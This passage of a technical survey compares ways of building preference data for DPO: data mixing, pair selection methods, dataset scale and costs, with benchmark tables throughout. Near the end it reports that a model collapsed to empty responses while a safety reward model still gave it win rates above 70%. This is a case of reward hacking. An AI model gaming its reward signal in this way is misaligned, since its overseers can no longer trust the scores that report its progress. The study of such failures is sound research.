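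### Multi-model pairs in safety training

The choice of authors may matter more for safety than for general ability. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and gave each the same SFT on general and safety data. They then trained them with DPO on 10,000 instructions, changing who wrote the responses:

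- **Own responses only:** a reward model picks the best and worst of several.
- **A pool of models:** a reward model picks the best and worst responses from six models of similar size, or from 11 models including GPT-4o.
- **Direct pairing:** a response by GPT-4o, by a larger open model, or from the original dataset is always chosen over the model's own.

For safety instructions, the measure was the share of responses to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of jailbreak tests, that GPT-4o gave its worst harmfulness rating. Models trained only on their own responses were the safest in every family. Those trained on the pools came next, and those trained with direct pairing did worst. As in *AIR*, direct pairing did worse than flexible roles, but here purely on-policy data beat the mixture.

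Wang and colleagues give evidence, missing from *AIR*, that a model could lower its training loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o without learning which requests to refuse. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the model trained on pairs of its own responses. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's chosen responses from the rejected ones by a wide margin. This evidence is still correlational, because the datasets also differ in quality and score gap.

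The test uses only 100 requests, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score, and the general benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem because they consist of multiple-choice questions, such as those in MMLU. On these benchmarks, all the methods scored within about two percentage points of each other. Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that multi-model data improves general performance, but their results show no such gain. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor way to detect the differences in chat quality that He and colleagues measured.

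Wang and colleagues' advice to use the model's own responses seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that a model became less safe after DPO on pairs that were too similar. The two are probably compatible, because what matters is the content of the pairs. Wang and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several samples, which would often have paired a refusal with a harmful answer. Unlike a pair of refusals, such a pair teaches the model to refuse, even though the model wrote both responses. A developer making safety data could therefore keep sampling from the model until one response refuses and another complies, and drop the instruction if that never happens.

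## How the gains add up and whether more data can replace them

After testing the components separately, He and colleagues combined the options that had done best. They started with ordinary preference data, annotated with the plain pairwise prompt and paired without regard to margin or quality. They then made five cumulative changes, one at a time. Every dataset had 14,000 pairs, and the training settings stayed the same.

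| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench | Arena-Hard | Eurus | LiveBench | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.8 | 12.50 | 13.8 | 55.77 | 24.3 | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary preference data | 65.1 | 25.65 | 30.2 | 56.81 | 24.1 | 40.37 | +6.34 |
| Pointwise scoring | 68.3 | 26.47 | 33.8 | 57.79 | 24.4 | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Also moderate margins | 70.0 | 25.80 | 33.8 | 57.48 | 25.9 | 42.60 | +0.45 |
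| Also high-scoring responses | 71.3 | 29.25 | 35.4 | 57.96 | 25.9 | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| Also mixed authorship | 70.4 | 31.22 | 36.8 | 58.11 | 26.5 | 44.61 | +0.65 |
| Also low-variance instructions | 72.3 | 32.43 | 38.9 | 58.38 | 26.4 | 45.68 | +1.07 |

The five changes together add 5.31 points to the result from ordinary data. Changes to the response pairs account for 2.46 points, the annotations for 1.78 and the instructions for 1.07. But He and colleagues made three changes to the response pairs, averaging 0.82 points each, and only one each to the annotations and instructions, so the ranking of the components depends partly on the number of changes made to each.

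These gains are also much smaller than the gaps in the separate experiments. High-scoring pairs beat low-scoring ones by 9.35 points there, but they beat a normal mixture by only 1.36 points here. A developer whose data is already reasonable should expect gains closer to 1.36 points.

### Why the order of the changes matters

Suppose a model scores 40 with ordinary data, 42 after change A alone, 41 after change B alone and 45 after both. If the developer makes change A first, A appears to add 2 points and B appears to add 3. In the opposite order, B appears to add 1 point and A appears to add 4. The total gain is 5 points either way, but the gain credited to each change depends on the order.

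One solution is to average over the possible orders. If $v$ is the score with a given set of changes, A's share is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(42-40)+\tfrac{1}{2}(45-41) = 3$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no changes. B's share is 2, and the shares add up to the total gain of 5. Game theorists call this the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among the people who produced it.

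The drawback of averaging over orders is that it requires a factorial design, which takes many training runs. Two changes need four datasets, *AIR*'s three components would need eight, and its five separate changes would need 32. *AIR* trained on six of those 32. Training on all 32 with three random seeds each would take 96 runs.

He and colleagues say each component contributes independently and the components reinforce one another. Their experiment can't establish either claim. In the invented example, reinforcement is visible because the two changes together give 45, while adding their separate gains would give only 43. *AIR* doesn't allow this comparison because, after pointwise scoring, it tested each change only on top of the earlier ones.

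The order probably affected the figures. The variance filter removes wide margins, so it would have had more to remove if it had come before the margin rule, and some of the gain credited to the margin rule might then have been credited to the instructions. The margin and quality thresholds also depend on the annotator's scores, so their value could differ with pairwise scoring.

Training settings can interact with the data too. Lambert and colleagues found an example when they tuned the learning rate for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, using two mixes of preference data on an older SFT model:

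| Learning rate | Mix of four sources | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

The four-source mix scores 1.6 points higher than the final mix at the higher learning rate but 3.2 points lower at the lower one. A team that compared the mixes only at the higher rate would have rejected the better dataset. *AIR* used one learning rate throughout, so its gains may depend partly on that setting.

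### Which benchmarks improved

Compared with ordinary preference data, the five changes raised Arena-Hard by 8.7 points, MT-Bench by 7.2 (after converting its ten-point scale to 100), WildBench by 6.8, LiveBench by 2.3 and Eurus by 1.6. The first three benchmarks are scored by judge models and account for about 85% of the total gain, so the average mostly reflects how highly those judges rate the model's conversation.

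One possible explanation is that preference training mainly changes how a model answers, which shows in open-ended conversation. Another is that the pairs taught the model what judge models reward. The annotator was a Llama model and the benchmark judges were versions of GPT-4, so the model that annotated the pairs didn't also judge the results. But different judges can favor similar responses, as Li and colleagues' leakage scores suggest for Llama and GPT-4o. He and colleagues saw no clear length bias in their annotator's scores, but they don't report how long the trained models' responses were.

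The gain from ordinary preference data depends even more on judges. About 97% of its improvement over the starting model came from the three judge-scored benchmarks, and LiveBench fell slightly. The five changes added 3.9 points to Eurus and LiveBench combined, compared with 0.8 from ordinary data, so careful design improved tasks with checkable answers. That improvement is modest, and part of it could be chance, since a LiveBench score near 25 on 1,136 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On this evidence, a developer who mainly wants better maths or coding would have little reason to follow *AIR*'s recipe.

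### The arguments for design and for scale

The argument for careful design depends on four assumptions: pairs differ greatly in what a model learns from them, scores can identify the useful ones, bad pairs make the model worse, and biased labels stay biased however many a developer collects. If the model also learns less from each new pair from the same source, then beyond a moderate dataset size, improving the data should help more than adding to it.

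There are four main arguments for scale. First, random errors average out. Second, new instructions can teach skills missing from an existing pool, which filtering cannot add. Third, the scores used for filtering come from judge models or reward models, so a filter may also select for those models' biases. Fourth, selection needs a large pool, and the money spent on that pool could have bought more training pairs. If these points hold, a developer should filter lightly and collect as much varied data as possible.

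*AIR* doesn't show whether more data can replace these gains, because every dataset in its combined experiment was the same size. He and colleagues don't claim that their 14,000 pairs replace a large dataset. They expect the gains to continue at larger sizes, but they didn't test this.

Their earlier experiment on judging prompts allows a rough comparison because it used 30,000 pairs. Slightly more than doubling the data added 1.1 points with plain pairwise scoring and 1.3 with pointwise scoring. The final 14,000 pairs still beat the 30,000 unselected pointwise pairs by 2.2 points. These are single runs, and the two experiments may have drawn their candidate responses differently.

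### Adding pairs to the same dataset

Ivison and colleagues also trained on several datasets at two sizes, although their aim was to make the datasets equal for a comparison with PPO. They cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, the size of their UltraFeedback set. These are the averages for their 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 56.8 before preference training:

| Dataset | Full size | Average with 60,908 pairs | Average at full size |
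|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Each doubling of the number of pairs improved scores, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 points. StackExchange has eight times as much data as UltraFeedback, but the model trained on it scored 3.2 points lower. SHP-2, another set of 500,000 pairs collected from the web, barely improved on the starting model at 56.9. With 9,270 pairs, HelpSteer did almost as well as HH-RLHF. For these datasets, the source of the data mattered more than its size.

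Extra data benefits reward models more visibly, but the benefit may not carry over to the models they train. When Ivison and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with a mixture of about 260,000 pairs, their 13B reward model's RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8, while the 70B reward model gained only 0.3 points. At both sizes, PPO training with the mixture's reward model gave a slightly lower average score than with the UltraFeedback one. The mixture also added new kinds of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

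### Adding new instructions

The evidence that more data helps is better when the extra data brings new instructions. When Lambert and colleagues enlarged a Tülu 3 preference dataset in which no instruction appeared twice, scores rose noticeably on several benchmarks. They then enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by making more pairs from the same four responses to each instruction. The average score stayed about the same, with small losses on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and the reading test DROP. This is plausible because additional pairs from the same responses mostly repeat comparisons that the dataset already implies.

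The final mixes had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Their instructions came from the SFT data, UltraFeedback, WildChat and sets of requests with precise constraints. Models trained on these mixes beat models trained on UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 points at 70 billion.

The datasets differ in more than size. Tülu 3's responses came from newer models, including its own SFT model, and GPT-4o scored them. When Lambert and colleagues kept the instructions from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref but generated new responses and annotations, the trained models improved, so some of the advantage over UltraFeedback probably comes from better pairs. The choice of judge had little effect. Across five judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, average scores using 10,000 UltraFeedback instructions ranged only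 from 56.6 to 57.3.

New instructions didn't always help, even when they targeted a particular skill. Preference pairs for invented maths and coding tasks didn't improve maths or coding, and slightly lowered the average score. Similar pairs for following precise instructions did improve that skill. To make them, GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in a request, and a response to the relaxed request served as the rejected response to the original. Each rejected response therefore had a known flaw, which may explain why these pairs helped more than the maths and coding pairs.

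Lambert and colleagues chose the final mix by trying many combinations, and some of the score differences between them are hard to trust. Adding WildChat instructions that weren't used in SFT lowered the best combination's average score from 62.27 to 61.55. But two combinations with the same listed sources scored 62.27 and 61.25, so a drop of 0.7 could easily be noise or the result of an unlisted difference.

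### Selecting a small part of a dataset

In *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the researchers kept a tenth of UltraFeedback and compared it with both a random tenth and the full dataset. Their method, BeeS, looks for pairs on which two different sources agree:

1. Train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with DPO on 2,000 random pairs.
2. Compute each pair's implicit margin under this model, and its margin under the Skywork reward model.
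3. Convert each margin into a probability that the label is correct, by cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and keep the pairs with the highest result.

The combined probability is

$$p = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, the result is 0.69, the same as when both give 0.6. A high score from one source therefore can't produce a high result when the other source's score is low.

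These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Own responses" means a version of UltraFeedback in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses:

| Model and data | Before training | Random 10% | Selected 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, UltraFeedback | 9.6 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.9 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, own responses | 9.6 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
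| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own responses | 22.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 |

The random subset is the useful control because it has the same number of pairs and updates as the selected subset. The selected subset beat it by 4.9 to 10.1 points. The full dataset also beat it, by up to 8.3 points, so quantity mattered when the pairs weren't selected. The selected tenth beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points, a smaller lead than the roughly 4 points that Deng and colleagues emphasise from the ordinary win rates. On Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest model they tested, the length-controlled lead was only 0.2 points.

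Another experiment supports the claim that bad pairs do damage. Deng and colleagues trained a 3B model on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose labels disagreed most with scores from the Skywork reward model. Its win rate on the original AlpacaEval, which has an easier baseline, was 25.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on 2,000 random pairs. This doesn't prove that all those labels were wrong, because GPT-4 scored the test and Skywork may favor the same kinds of responses. Selection by Skywork's margin also did slightly worse than random selection on HH-RLHF, so the reward model isn't a reliable filter for every kind of data. Training on the full HH-RLHF dataset gave a score of 92.0, slightly above the 90.3 from the BeeS subset.

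BeeS keeps the pairs with the widest margins, which seems to contradict *AIR*'s recommendation of moderate ones. One difference is that BeeS uses scorers that didn't produce the labels, so a wide margin is evidence that GPT-4's label is right. A wide margin from the original annotator may only show that one response was very poor.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead found that the middle of the range was best. They measured a pair's influence as the dot product of two gradients:

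$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on separate validation pairs. A positive value means that a small training step on the pair would also lower the validation loss. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each. The lowest third made the model worse at ranking new pairs. The highest third helped briefly, but then the loss on new pairs rose, which suggests overfitting. The middle third improved the model steadily.

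Because influence is slow to compute, Zhang and colleagues used two faster measures instead: the pair's implicit margin, and how much the pair's loss falls when a model trained on the validation pairs replaces the current model. They kept pairs in the middle range of both, which left 52% to 64% of the data.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on the selected 64% of pairs instead of all of them raised its win rate against the SFT model from 78.4% to 87.1% on AlpacaEval, and from 81.4% to 88.4% on Arena-Hard. A random 64% scored 75.9% and 81.3%, so dropping a third of the data at random lowered the win rates only slightly. A model trained on only the dropped pairs still beat the SFT model 61.2% of the time on AlpacaEval, so those pairs had some value, but adding them to the selected pairs made the result worse.

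Selecting pairs with different models produced different sets, with more overlap within a model family than between families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model, so a pair that helps one model could harm another. If so, a developer can't assume that a carefully filtered dataset will bring the same benefit to a different model. But the dependence can't be total, because Deng and colleagues used a small Llama model to select pairs that also improved Mistral and Qwen models.

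Both studies used judge models or reward models to evaluate chat, and neither tested whether selection preserves maths, coding or factual knowledge in these comparisons. They show that filtering can outweigh a large difference in dataset size on conversation benchmarks, but they provide little evidence against broad coverage.

### Selecting pairs before labelling

Selection could save much more if developers could identify useful pairs before paying for labels, an approach called active learning. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO against picking pairs at random. The active method picked the instructions on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest implicit margin in either direction.

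They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small older reward model, to GPT-5. The table shows a selection of the results, each the mean of three seeds. Win rates are against the SFT model, and the accuracy columns show the change in percentage points across seven standard benchmarks.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
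|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| General, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

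Random selection had a higher mean win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It was ahead in all six combinations with judges from the GPT-5 family, by 3.4 to 18.7 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses already supply varied and relevant pairs, so active selection can add little.

They also think active selection can prevent collapse in fragile models. The Gemma-2B row supports this, but the last row shows the opposite, so the benefit isn't dependable. The standard deviations in both rows are large because some seeds collapsed while others trained normally.

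One of these collapses came in a run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety. All 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet Beaver still gave the model a win rate above 70%. Beaver was unusually bad at judging empty text, and this doesn't mean that *AIR*'s gains are false. But a win rate can be very misleading, which is a good reason to check ability separately when the same kind of judge supplies both the labels and the result.

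Oh and colleagues' findings are compatible with the evidence for filtering UltraFeedback. Deng and Zhang and their colleagues selected pairs that already had labels, so they could remove any that looked wrong. Active selection happens before the labels exist, so it can't do this. Choosing pairs with a large implicit margin may even be wasteful, because DPO learns little from pairs the model already ranks correctly. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so a method based on variety rather than uncertainty might do better.

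### What selection costs

Selected datasets look small because the counts leave out what the developers generated and then discarded:

| Procedure | Pairs available | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| *AIR*, combined experiment | Up to 944,000 | 14,000 |
| Deng and colleagues, UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Deng and colleagues, each online round | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Tülu 3, constraint pairs checked by program | Over 66,000 | About 26,000 |

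The *AIR* figure assumes that all 33,717 ShareGPT instructions went through the standard procedure. Each instruction's eight responses form 28 pairs, so the total is $33{,}717\times28 = 944{,}076$, including ties. *AIR* doesn't report how many pairs passed its filters, so some of the 930,000 unused pairs may have been good.

Discarding pairs isn't always worthwhile. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used a program to remove pairs whose chosen response didn't meet the constraints in its instruction, which were about 60% of the total. The remaining pairs raised the IFEval score by only 1 point over the baseline mix and slightly lowered the average score, so the final mix used the unfiltered set.

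For *AIR*, the number of responses is a better measure of the work required than the number of pairs. The models wrote about 270,000 responses, and the judge scored each one. With the same amount of generation and scoring, a developer could have collected two responses to each of 135,000 instructions and, after removing ties, trained on nearly 135,000 ordinary pairs. A fair test of design against scale would compare those pairs with the selected 14,000.

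A rough estimate suggests that more data could add about as much as selection. Either approach can use pointwise scoring, so the gain to match is the 3.5 points that selection added after that step. Going from 14,000 pairs to 135,000 is about 3.3 doublings, which would add 3.9 points at the rate implied by *AIR*'s pointwise runs. At the rates in Ivison and colleagues' datasets, it would add only 0.7 to 1.7 points, although they used different benchmarks and a different model. The larger dataset would also need another source of instructions, since ShareGPT has too few.

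Filtering after annotation saves training time, which is often the cheapest part of the process. The 8B Tülu 3 model took 10 hours to train with DPO on eight H100 GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, training on its 271,409 pairs cost $240, whereas Geng and colleagues estimate the GPT-4o fees for a dataset of that size at about $10,000. The 70B model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, which would cost about $3,650 at the same price, so a smaller dataset saves more when the model is large.

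Filters vary widely in how much computation they need. On 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues' exact influence calculation took almost 10 hours on one H100, while their faster measures took 5 minutes, not counting the time to train the two models that supply them. One of those models needs a pass over the training data before selection begins, so the method improves the result without saving much computation.

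In Oh and colleagues' experiments, each cycle of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. They consider this 20-fold overhead hard to justify, but it would matter little if people were supplying the labels. At $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, less than the 36 cents Bansal and colleagues paid for each human comparison. Even if a cycle produced only one label, active selection would save money if it halved the number of human labels needed. So far, however, it hasn't reduced that number.
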